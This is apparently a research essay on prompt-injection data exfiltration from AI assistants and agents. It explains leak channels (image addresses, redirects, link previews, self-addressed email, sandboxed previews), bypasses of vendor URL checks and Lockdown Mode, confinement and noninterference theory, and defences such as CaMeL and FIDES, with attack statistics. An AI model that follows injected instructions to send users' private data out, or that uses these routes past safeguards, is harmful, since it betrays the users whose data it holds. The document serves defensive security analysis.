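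A trusted site can also redirect a request to a site that isn't on the list, as in Tenable's attack through Bing's search links. OpenAI cites such redirects as one reason trusted-site lists aren't enough.

Checking every step of a redirect would solve this. Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) announced a public test of a browser feature that does so. The browser checks each connection the page makes, including any redirect, against a list of permitted addresses supplied by the website. The feature also covers several kinds of connection other than image and script loads. Google planned the test for Chrome versions 148 to 151 and advised websites to keep their existing protections in the meantime.

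However, a browser can check only its own connections. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, a listed Microsoft service contacted the attacker, so a connection allowlist that included the service wouldn't have stopped either leak. To stop these leaks, Microsoft would have to take the service off the list or prevent it from fetching addresses that the model supplies.

Data can leak even through an email to the user's own inbox. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, published in May 2026, in which the agent could email the user without asking for approval. The message went to the person who owned the data, but it could contain images from outside servers. Opening it sent requests to those servers, and the image addresses could include links for downloading the user's files.

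### Exits the list didn't cover

Some requests don't go through the list. Superhuman's assistant could open any web address when it searched the web, so an attacker didn't need Google Forms. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, Cowork's web search and page fetching bypass its network controls, which is documented but easy to miss. Salesforce's Trusted URLs feature removes addresses from displayed answers, but PromptArmor notes that an agent's use of other tools needs separate defences.

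In November 2025, Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reported that data could leave Antigravity through a separate tool for reading web addresses or through images in the chat. Seven months later, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) demonstrated another leak through chat images. Antigravity showed the user an approval prompt, but the prompt described the action in harmless terms and omitted the command and the destination.

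These are gaps in coverage, like the ChatGPT apps that lacked the url_safe check, but they limit what a vendor gains by correcting a list. Removing webhook.site from Antigravity's default list would have stopped PromptArmor's attack but would not have affected the chat images.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists worked on a more general version of this problem decades before AI chat products. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except the person using it. He was concerned with people who run someone else's program on their own private data and don't want the program's owner to learn that data.

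An AI assistant that has followed an outsider's instruction poses a similar problem, because it needs the user's data to do its job but may be acting for the outsider.

Lampson gave six examples of how a program could leak and sorted the methods into three categories:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, then or later. A shared file is one example.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for using it, which could have other information encoded in it.
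- Covert channels are things that nobody intended for communication, such as how heavily the program loads the computer.

Google Forms and Anthropic's file storage fit the description of storage channels. In both cases the assistant wrote data to a place it was allowed to use, and an outsider read it there.

A program that can't store anything or contact any other program would be much easier to confine but impractical for most purposes. Lampson therefore proposed that if a confined program calls a program that isn't trusted, the called program must be confined too. EchoLeak and SearchLeak show why this rule matters, because Microsoft's CSP confined the browser but not Teams or Bing.

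Lampson thought a designer would have to list and block every possible channel, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. A list of trusted destinations has the same problem. It is an allowlist of servers, but the vendor also has to find and block everything an outsider could do with those servers. Vendors have often done this one report at a time, as they would with a denylist.

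Lampson suggested dealing with covert channels by making the program's visible behaviour follow a pattern that the user chooses. This might mean slowing the program down or having it make disk reads it doesn't need. Because this could be inefficient, he also considered limiting how much information a channel can carry. Rehberger's suggestion to limit the number of images in a ChatGPT answer is a modern example of the second approach.

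### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) precisely defined what it means for a system not to leak, and called this property noninterference. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second later sees.

For a secret, the idea can be written as an equation. Let O(s) be everything an outsider observes when the secret is s. Noninterference requires that

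O(s) = O(s′)

for every pair of possible secrets s and s′, with everything else kept the same. In other words, if someone ran the system twice and changed only the secret, the outsider would see no difference. The outsider then learns nothing about the secret, because what they observe doesn't depend on it.

Even a single image on a listed site can leak private information. Suppose an assistant can load one image from such a site, and an outsider can see whether the site received a request for it. The image's address never changes and contains nothing private. The outsider instructs the assistant to load the image only if two companies mentioned in the user's email are planning to merge. The outsider can then tell whether a merger is planned by checking whether the site received a request. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the outsider has learned one bit of information.

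*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Chidera, 2022) summarizes one of Lampson's examples, which works the same way. Some systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A program that can only read the file can still choose whether to open it, and another program can test whether the file is open.

This leak comes from the connection between the secret and the choice of whether to load the picture. Checking the picture's destination wouldn't stop the leak, because the site is on the list, and checking the address for private data wouldn't help either. Loading a permitted picture and not loading it are both acceptable behaviour, so the connection appears only when the two possible runs are compared. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, a survey of the field, makes the general point that security properties "cannot be captured by simply outlawing certain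 behaviours".

The assistant would satisfy noninterference if it loaded the picture in both cases or in neither. Choosing among fixed addresses, as in ZombieAgent, violated noninterference in the same way as loading the picture in only one case.

Strict noninterference would prevent many useful tasks. An agent that books a restaurant has to tell the restaurant when the user wants to eat, even if that time comes from a private calendar. A vendor therefore has to allow some information out and decide who may receive it. Leaking one bit is also often harmless, though the answer to the question about the merger could be very valuable.

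### What a destination list can guarantee

If every request passes through the check, a destination list guarantees that the product directly contacts only listed servers. This stops the original image leak. An attacker then has to find a listed site with a suitable feature or a listed domain that is for sale.

A list of trusted destinations can still leak because a listed site may share the data it receives or may have changed owners since it was listed. The assistant's choice of requests can also reveal private data. When requests depend on private data, the list can keep that data from outsiders only if they can't observe the requests to any listed site or anything that results from them.

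Few sites meet this condition. When Anthropic let developers restrict Claude's web fetching to chosen domains, Willison wrote that finding domains attackers can't use for exfiltration was "a tricky proposition". The most promising option is a short list of servers the vendor runs itself, but Anthropic still had to check whose account each request to its own API was using.

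## Which redesigns have been tried, and have they held?

Most redesigns have stopped the leak their designers had in mind, but researchers have found ways around several of them. In some cases an AI leaked data through its choice among permitted addresses, and in others the product still had a feature that the redesign didn't cover. The designs with the strongest guarantees come from research groups. They do well against benchmark attacks, but agents that use them usually complete fewer tasks.

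### Images that load only on a click

In July 2023 Anthropic stopped Claude from loading images automatically. Rehberger had shown that instructions in an uploaded file could make Claude put the conversation into an image's address. He reported the leak on 12 July, and Anthropic closed the report two weeks later. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Claude now seemed to show a "Show Image" button in place of the image.

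The button holds back every image request until the user clicks, no matter how the model wrote the image or which server it points to. Users have to click once for each picture. Rehberger thought the fix stopped the automatic leak but wasn't perfect. A click still sends the private data, and someone who has just asked for a summary has little reason to distrust a picture in it.

Rehberger's later attack on Claude used the code tool's network access and didn't need an image. This is weak evidence that the button worked, but it also shows that the button protected little of the product.

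GitHub made a smaller change in June 2024 to Copilot Chat, its assistant for programmers. Willison reports in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that GitHub disabled images from untrusted domains. Users can still see images from trusted sites, but the guarantee is weaker than Claude's because it has the weaknesses of any list of trusted destinations.

### Anthropic's rule for opening web pages

A research agent may open dozens of pages, so asking the user to approve each one would defeat the agent's purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI have both instead used URL provenance checks, which look at where a URL came from.

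Anthropic released a tool in September 2025 that lets Claude fetch web pages but not addresses that Claude has made up. Willison quotes the documentation, which permitted an address only if it had already appeared in one of these places:

- a message from the user
- a result from one of the developer's own tools
- a result from an earlier web search or page fetch

Claude's tool for opening addresses refuses any address that hasn't appeared before. This blocks an outsider who tells Claude to add private data to an address and open it, because adding the data creates a new address. Willison tried this in the consumer version of Claude and found that the rule worked.

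He also saw a weakness immediately, because developers often paste outside text into the user's message, where an attacker's address would count as the user's own. Anthropic acknowledged that some risk remained and recommended using the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data.

In July 2026, Willison described a gap that Ayush Paul had found. The tool could open links from pages it had already fetched, including pages written by an attacker. Paul built a site that offered Claude one set of links after another. The links Claude followed spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, which it remembered from earlier chats. The site showed these links only to Claude, so a person checking it would have seen nothing suspicious.

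Claude followed the rule throughout, because every address came from a page it had fetched. As with ZombieAgent, the rule depended on the false assumption that an address the model didn't write can't carry private data.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it didn't pay Paul a bounty. It closed the gap by restricting the tool to addresses that the user entered or that Anthropic's search tool returned, so an attacker's page can no longer supply new links during a chat. The restriction also stops Claude from following links from one page to the next, as people normally do when they browse.

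### OpenAI's index of public addresses

OpenAI's check, the stronger version of url_safe, relies on an index of addresses its crawler has already found on the public web. Paul's method of creating links during the chat wouldn't work against this check, because the crawler would have to find each link first.

When an address isn't in the index, the system either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning. According to OpenAI, the warning can explain that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. This also affects harmless addresses, such as those of pages too new for the crawler to have found. The warning leaves the final decision to the user, as Claude's image button does.

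OpenAI reasons that an address that was public before the conversation is "much less likely" to contain the user's data. But OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper that data can leak letter by letter through public addresses, according to Embrace The Red. Rehberger adds there that anyone with a fairly large website probably already has enough pages in the index for this.

He mentions that a browser may reuse a stored copy of a page and send no second request, and that requests may arrive in the wrong order. Both problems make a leak less reliable for an attacker, but neither prevents it.

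According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the check applies to several actions, including page visits in the Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research. The small programs that Canvas and ChatGPT Apps run inside ChatGPT have a different safeguard, a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent.

The same article describes a 2025 attack email that looked like routine office correspondence and succeeded in half of the tests. Filters that sort incoming text into safe and malicious usually miss such emails, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie. OpenAI therefore tries to limit what an attacker can do after fooling the model, rather than relying on recognizing attacks.

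### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that turns off many of the features an attacker could use to steal data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organizations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and self-serve Business accounts on 4 June, the only date The Hacker News gives.

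In this mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. Deep Research and Agent Mode are unavailable. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, and it may not display images in ordinary answers. Code written in Canvas can't use the network.

Users lose some of ChatGPT's most useful features, and the stored pages may be out of date. OpenAI says most people don't need the setting and recommends it for those at higher risk, such as executives and security teams. Personal users can turn it off for a single chat.

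Lockdown Mode doesn't guarantee that data can't leak, according to OpenAI's help page for the setting. It has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In workspaces managed by an organization, it doesn't automatically turn off every connected app, so administrators have to choose which ones to allow.

OpenAI advises those administrators not to enable actions that change something, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the effect. This is close to the noninterference test, which depends on what an outsider can observe.

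Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, thought Lockdown Mode looked very good. He liked that its rules are deterministic and don't rely on an AI model, which an attacker could also fool. But he pointed out that offering such a mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

### Intercepting an action or withdrawing permission

The security company Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode, using a flaw that OpenAI fixed on 18 September 2026. The flaw was in a feature that previews a web page when a chat contains its code. The preview runs in a sandbox, which should have kept the page from contacting outside servers without the user's consent.

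ChatGPT intercepted the preview's direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's settings still allowed new windows and let them escape its restrictions. Check Point reached the function that opens windows by a route ChatGPT wasn't intercepting.

Intercepting an action has the same weakness as a denylist, because the developer has to anticipate every way of requesting it. If the sandbox doesn't grant permission for the action, the browser refuses it however it is requested. Similarly, MySpace could only filter out scripts in style rules, but a browser maker could stop supporting them.

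The attack used a capability that the preview still had. It didn't defeat the parts of Lockdown Mode that had removed a capability, such as live browsing. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw by adding safeguards on its own servers. It doesn't say whether OpenAI withdrew the permission or intercepted the second route as well.

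### Link previews and emails to oneself

A vendor can close the image leak in its own product, but the leak can return when another program displays the AI's output. Slack, Discord and Telegram, for example, show a preview of a linked page under a message. They request the link's address to make the preview, just as a click would.

*The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, August 2024) describes how link previews can leak private data. If a chatbot with access to such data posts a link containing some of it, the preview sends that data to the linked server before anyone clicks. Links are normally safer than images because they require a click, but previews remove that requirement. Rehberger had already noted that an app posting to Slack can turn off previews for its messages.

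This remedy was simple and public, but it didn't become standard. In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, was vulnerable by default when people used it through Telegram. Turning off one setting stopped the leak but also removed previews for the agent's links. PromptArmor says messaging companies should offer the setting, and agent developers should use it or let their users decide.

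The Copilot Cowork leak of May 2026 also came through a second display, the user's own email. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a further login, so an attacker who received one in an image address could fetch the file. Willison calls preventing such leaks the biggest challenge in designing agents.

These cases show that a vendor has to apply click-to-load images or provenance checks everywhere an AI's output might appear, including in other companies' software. They don't show that either measure fails where vendors apply it.

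### Warning the model or blocking the request

Previews can also bring in an attacker's instructions. Many assistants automatically read the title, description and text of a page whose address appears in a chat. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that material contains an instruction to send out private data.

The researchers, who work at eBay, built an agent around qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. They put a secret in its working text and asked it to summarize a web page. In all they ran 480 trials, 30 for each combination of three choices:

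- whether the instruction was in the page's title, description, body or link text
- whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects
- whether the instruction told the agent to send the secret whole or in four pieces

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks, its final answer looked harmless, so a check on the answer would have missed those attacks. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, it never contacted that server.

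Splitting the secret made each request less revealing but the attack less reliable. Requests reached the attacker in 238 of the 240 runs where the agent was told to send the secret whole, and in 185 of the 240 where it was told to split it.

Lan and colleagues then compared defences in a separate set of 270 runs, using the simplest version of the attack. Some defences were meant to persuade the model, and others checked its requests.

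| Defence | Agent attempted a request | Request reached attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Security rules in the model's instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking outside text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Rules and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| Denylist of suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
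| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist gives the clearest result. The model followed the attacker's instruction every time, and the request failed every time.

The other perfect scores are less informative. The filter for random-looking text never had a request to block, so the experiment didn't really test it. The denylist did as well as the allowlist, but the attacker didn't try to get around it. The researchers also chose a domain that was obviously not on the allowlist, and they warn that a real attacker could use a redirect or a compromised site on a trusted domain.

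The researchers deliberately made the attack easy by placing the secret in plain view and giving the model almost no other instructions, so the 88% figure isn't an estimate of the risk in current products. They tested only one model, and they didn't test their argument that larger models might be more vulnerable because larger models follow instructions better.

For stronger protection, they suggest tracking which parts of an agent's information came from outsiders. CaMeL and FIDES do this.

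### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, which was to divide the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize some meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague:

1. A "privileged" model reads the request and writes a short program: find the notes, summarize them and email the summary to the colleague.
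2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes without showing them to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model, which can't use any tools, writes the summary.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks where the data came from and whether the security policy lets it go to that recipient.

An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but it can't add a second email to the program. Under the guarantee, outside text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs but can't create a new one. The policy check is meant to catch leaks that don't need a new step, such as an altered recipient.

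CaMeL was first tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hidden attacks. It stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a similar share of tasks, according to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger drop in performance when testing CaMeL with five models on 112 tasks that require several agents to work together. The success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points, so the loss may shrink as models improve. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model must write its program before any data arrives, so the researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance.

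CaMeL's guarantee also does not extend to a team of agents. In one experiment with three agents, each using CaMeL, the user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator got the details from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. The coordinator and the database agent treated an instruction hidden in the database as data, so it had no effect on them. But the coordinator included the instruction in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

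Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, so fixing a bug in any one agent wouldn't have helped. The researchers proved that this can happen in almost any team where one agent gives tasks to another and some tool returns untrusted text. However, they hadn't turned on any policies about where data could go, so they tested only part of CaMeL's protection.

Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and outside data between agents separately. It was tested with the same five models on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. On the 112 tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the score by a further 3.2 points.

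The results without CaMeL are also relevant to the question Lan and colleagues left open. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so newer models don't seem to be easier targets, at least for these attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for GPT-5.5, since attackers who adapted their methods in a large exercise had some success against every leading model tested.

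*CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express requirements about the whole run. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's defences and proposes an alternative with a formally verified interpreter. The paper's agent has so far run only AgentDojo's banking tasks, with some of CaMeL's policies.

### FIDES

Microsoft researchers designed FIDES, which attaches labels to everything an agent reads. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for whether the data is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label. Anything that includes untrusted text is untrusted, and the permitted readers are those who could read both pieces:

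readers(A and B together) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

If Ana and Ben may read one email, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may receive a summary of both.

Before the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending a message or making a payment, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. If the model has read untrusted text, the policy may block the action even if that text contained no attack.

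This rule would block a lot of an ordinary agent's useful work, because opening one email could prevent the agent from acting. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also get a restricted answer, such as a yes or no on whether an email requests a meeting. Costa and colleagues consider a single yes or no unlikely to carry an injection. They left restricted answers out of their benchmark tests because most of the tasks didn't need them.

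On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policies. With policies, none succeeded against the ordinary agent or FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring did count three successes against FIDES, but the researchers checked them by hand and concluded that they weren't real. The policies therefore provided the security, and the benefit of FIDES was in completing more tasks under them. This table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

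| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES did better than the ordinary agent with policies in every area except travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

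FIDES's perfect security score depends on correct data labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company deploying FIDES wouldn't have a list of future attacks, so it would have to decide which data to trust, and a wrong label could let an attack through.

The formal guarantee is also narrower than noninterference. It combines general safety rules with explicit secrecy, which covers private data that flows directly into an action. Noninterference would also cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of action. Costa and colleagues argue that their guarantee is enough to stop most practical attacks.

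A better model won't recover all of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks the payment because the instruction came from an untrusted file, even though the user wanted the agent to follow it.

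## How far does the comparison with web security hold?

The comparison with web security holds well for the step of the leak where the display requests a URL, because both involve browsers and markup. It holds less well for the step where a language model follows an outsider's instruction. Web developers can reliably separate code from data, but nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text for a model.

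### What the two problems have in common

A denylist has to cover every way of writing HTML that produces the unwanted effect, and nobody knows them all. Security researchers have tried to collect every HTML element and attribute that makes a browser contact an outside server, and they still invite additions. AI displays have the same problem because they turn answers into HTML. Markdown adds more ways to write the same thing, such as the second way of writing links that EchoLeak used.

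In both settings, two programs can also interpret the same text differently. Sanitizers and browsers parse HTML differently, and in EchoLeak the link filter and the display parsed Markdown differently. A language model, too, has its own way of interpreting text. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) tests what happens when developers reuse a web defence for a model. Many applications build their prompts with a template system made for web pages, which automatically escapes the characters that HTML uses for markup. But an attacker who targets a model forges different markup, the markers that separate the developer's instructions from the user's text.

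The escaping code worked correctly, but it applied a rule designed for browsers. It disabled all the forged markers in three of the six marking schemes that Rashidi examined, because those schemes happen to use the same characters as HTML. It disabled some in a fourth scheme and none in the other two. Across all the schemes and a control without markers, escaping reduced the share of trials in which GPT-4o mini abandoned its task from 68% to 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every attack with or without escaping.

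New features can also undermine filters in both fields. Edge's XSS filter broke when Microsoft changed how the browser downloads pages. *Takedown* (2025) describes a coding agent with a built-in tool for drawing diagrams. The diagrams could include images from outside servers, which the agent fetched without asking the user. A rule for images in ordinary Markdown might not cover images inside diagrams.

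Some AI applications have ordinary XSS vulnerabilities. If an application inserts a chatbot's answer into a page unsafely, an attacker can get the model to write a script that runs in the user's browser. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) concludes that the flaw is still the unsafe rendering of untrusted content, and that the model only changes how the attack is delivered. Web security fixes apply directly in this case.

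### An attack that needs no script

Unlike XSS, the image leak needs only a request, so a good defence against scripts may not affect it. Google's recommended policy against XSS, which Weichselbaum explains in *Mitigate cross-site scripting (XSS) with a strict Content Security Policy (CSP)*, restricts scripts, plug-ins and the base address for a page's relative links. It doesn't restrict images, so a chat product could follow the advice exactly and still leak data through them. Similarly, DOMPurify's default settings protect against XSS and a related attack on a page's own scripts, but controlling which outside resources a page requests is optional.

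Web developers had a reason to focus on scripts. Artur Janc, a Google engineer, wrote on a W3C mailing list in September 2016 that exfiltration on the web was nowhere near solved. He argued that preventing malicious scripts would solve it anyway, because "an attacker without script execution cannot easily extract the data".

An outsider who controls an AI assistant's answer gets much of what a script would provide, even if the page blocks every script. In an XSS attack, the script finds the private data and builds a request that contains it. An image tag that an attacker writes in advance can make a request, but it can't search the user's mail for something worth sending. An AI assistant can search the mail and write what it finds into the image's address.

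A few researchers had already considered attacks other than script injection. In *post-XSS landscape*, Zalewski (2011) announced notes on what attackers could still do if CSP and similar defences succeeded. Heiderich, Niemietz and colleagues (2012) studied the same question in *Scriptless Attacks*. Their work is a closer precedent for the image leak than most XSS research.

The web's record on stopping exfiltration is discouraging. Adam Barth, one of the XSS Auditor's designers, recalled in January 2010 that the web's first security model was based on stopping exfiltration. Netscape, which made the leading browser of the 1990s, abandoned that model for the same-origin policy, which browsers still use to limit what one site's scripts can read from another.

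AI vendors don't have to give up for the same reason. A browser has to support websites that constantly exchange data with other sites, while a chat display can do most of its job without automatically contacting an outside server. Claude, for example, has a "Show Image" button instead of loading the image automatically. Agents that browse the web are more like browsers, because they have to contact outside servers to be useful.

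Another web problem, the cross-site leak, may be a better comparison than XSS. In a cross-site leak, a malicious site learns something about a user's data on another site by observing side effects, such as whether a page loaded. *Finding All Cross-Site Needles in the DOM Stack* calls fixing these leaks "a cat-and-mouse game" because researchers find another variant after each fix. To end this cycle, it proposes loading a page in two states and listing every difference another site could observe.

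This test closely follows the definition of noninterference. A vendor could try something similar on a chat product by changing only the user's private data and checking whether the outgoing requests change. The vendor would have to repeat the test many times, since a model's answers vary even when the data stays the same.

### Instructions and data

The best case for the analogy comes from flaws that developers have largely brought under control. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with older flaws in which a program confuses data with instructions, and says that structural defenses worked against those flaws where detection failed. In SQL injection, for example, text typed into a website becomes part of a command to its database. Filters that looked for malicious text didn't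 solve this. Developers solved it with parameterized queries, which fix the command's structure before inserting the user's text as a value that can't change it. For XSS, the paper credits escaping and CSP.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against this comparison. David C, one of its technical directors, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, that fixes for SQL injection worked because databases treat commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can label some of that text as data, but no built-in rule stops the model from following instructions in it. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

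Narisetty and colleagues agree that models lack this separation, and list a fix for prompt injection as an open problem. Both accounts also recommend rules outside the model that limit what it can do. They disagree mainly about whether the comparison helps developers. David C worries that people with web security experience will expect a complete cure and build products that depend on one. That concern seems fair, since a developer who knows only that prompt injection resembles SQL injection would naturally look for the equivalent of a parameterized query.

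OpenAI prefers to compare an AI agent to a customer service worker. A company knows that some customers will lie to its staff, so it limits the refunds that any one employee can give. OpenAI combines this comparison with source-sink analysis, an older security method. An attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances).

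In the image leak, the source is the outside text and the sink is the image request. The source is hard to control because language models don't separate instructions from data, but the sink is ordinary software. A display has exact rules for what counts as an image, so a vendor can reliably stop it from loading any. But a vendor can't use those rules to tell whether loading a particular image would leak a secret, which is why checks on individual addresses missed the letter-by-letter leaks.

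### Filters against attackers who adapt

Prompt injections are harder to filter than scripts. A script can take many forms, but a browser's parser limits them. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because there are endless ways to reword an attack.

Tests with a fixed set of attacks can hide this weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

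Later studies found smaller but still substantial effects. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small open model. The highest success rate, averaged across the defences, was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks.

Leading models do better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

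A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 4.5 from a different test that used coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

The most recent of these results is from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that attacks from the same competition platform now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They replaced the human attackers with 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The agents tried to get a model to use a tool unrelated to the user's request.

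| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted, first 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted, all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |

The attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When Kurakin and colleagues used weaker Gemini models as attackers, no attack on Argon succeeded in any scenario during the first 150 attempts, so its apparent security depended on how capable the attacker was.

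These figures don't show how often an attacker could steal data from a Google product. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, and they chose harmless goals so that a model couldn't pass just by recognizing that an action was dangerous. In a smaller test with those defences on, their method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with at most 25 attempts per scenario.

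There is less evidence about how rules outside the model perform against attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues at the company LaunchSafe tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. Progent reduced the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. But this was a single handmade attack on one weak model, and the researchers don't treat the result as proof.

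Real products are a useful check on that result. OpenAI's ban on changing addresses and Anthropic's original rule for opening web pages were also fixed rules outside the model, but Babo and Paul found attacks that the rules allowed. An attacker can't get past a deterministic rule by luck, but the rule fails every time if its assumption is wrong.

### What AI vendors can do that browser makers couldn't

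AI vendors can deliver a fix much faster than browser makers could when XSS filters were in use. Lawrence wrote on text/plain that Chrome then had a new release every six weeks, while Internet Explorer took at least a few months. Bypasses kept working in the meantime. A vendor that runs its product on its own servers can protect every user as soon as the fix is ready.

Browsers have since become faster at delivering fixes. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, announced that Chrome would move from a four-week to a two-week release cycle on 8 September 2026. One reason was that AI tools and outside researchers were finding more bugs. Another was to shorten the time between when a fix appears in Chrome's public code, where attackers can study it, and when it reaches users. Organizations that need more time can stay on an eight-week cycle, according to Chrome for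 Developers' *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*.

Running a product centrally speeds up only the delivery of a fix. The vendor must first understand the problem and build the fix, which can take months. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers about four months after it was reported, according to Reddy and Gujral's timeline. Microsoft also took about three months to fix ReLeak's image attack. Superhuman, by contrast, disabled its vulnerable features within three days.

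Central control may also help a vendor notice attacks being prepared. Attackers could test an attack on a browser's filter privately on their own computers, but to test one on ChatGPT or Copilot they have to send it to the vendor. David C recommends logging a model's activity and investigating failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. The logs help only if someone examines them and can distinguish the tests from ordinary use.

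AI vendors' bigger advantage is control over the display. A browser filter had to work with pages that millions of other people had written. When the Auditor broke Facebook's chat, the Auditor's designers had to weaken it. An AI vendor often decides both which notation its model may use and how the product displays it, so the vendor can stop loading images automatically without breaking anyone else's website. The vendor loses this control when Slack or an email program displays the output.

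### Which lessons carry over

The lessons about displays and requests carry over well to AI output. The Auditor checked each script just before the browser would run it. In SearchLeak the sanitizer ran too late, which is a reason to check AI answers just before the browser renders them. The 2016 study of CSPs also anticipated the leaks through trusted services such as Google Forms and Bing.

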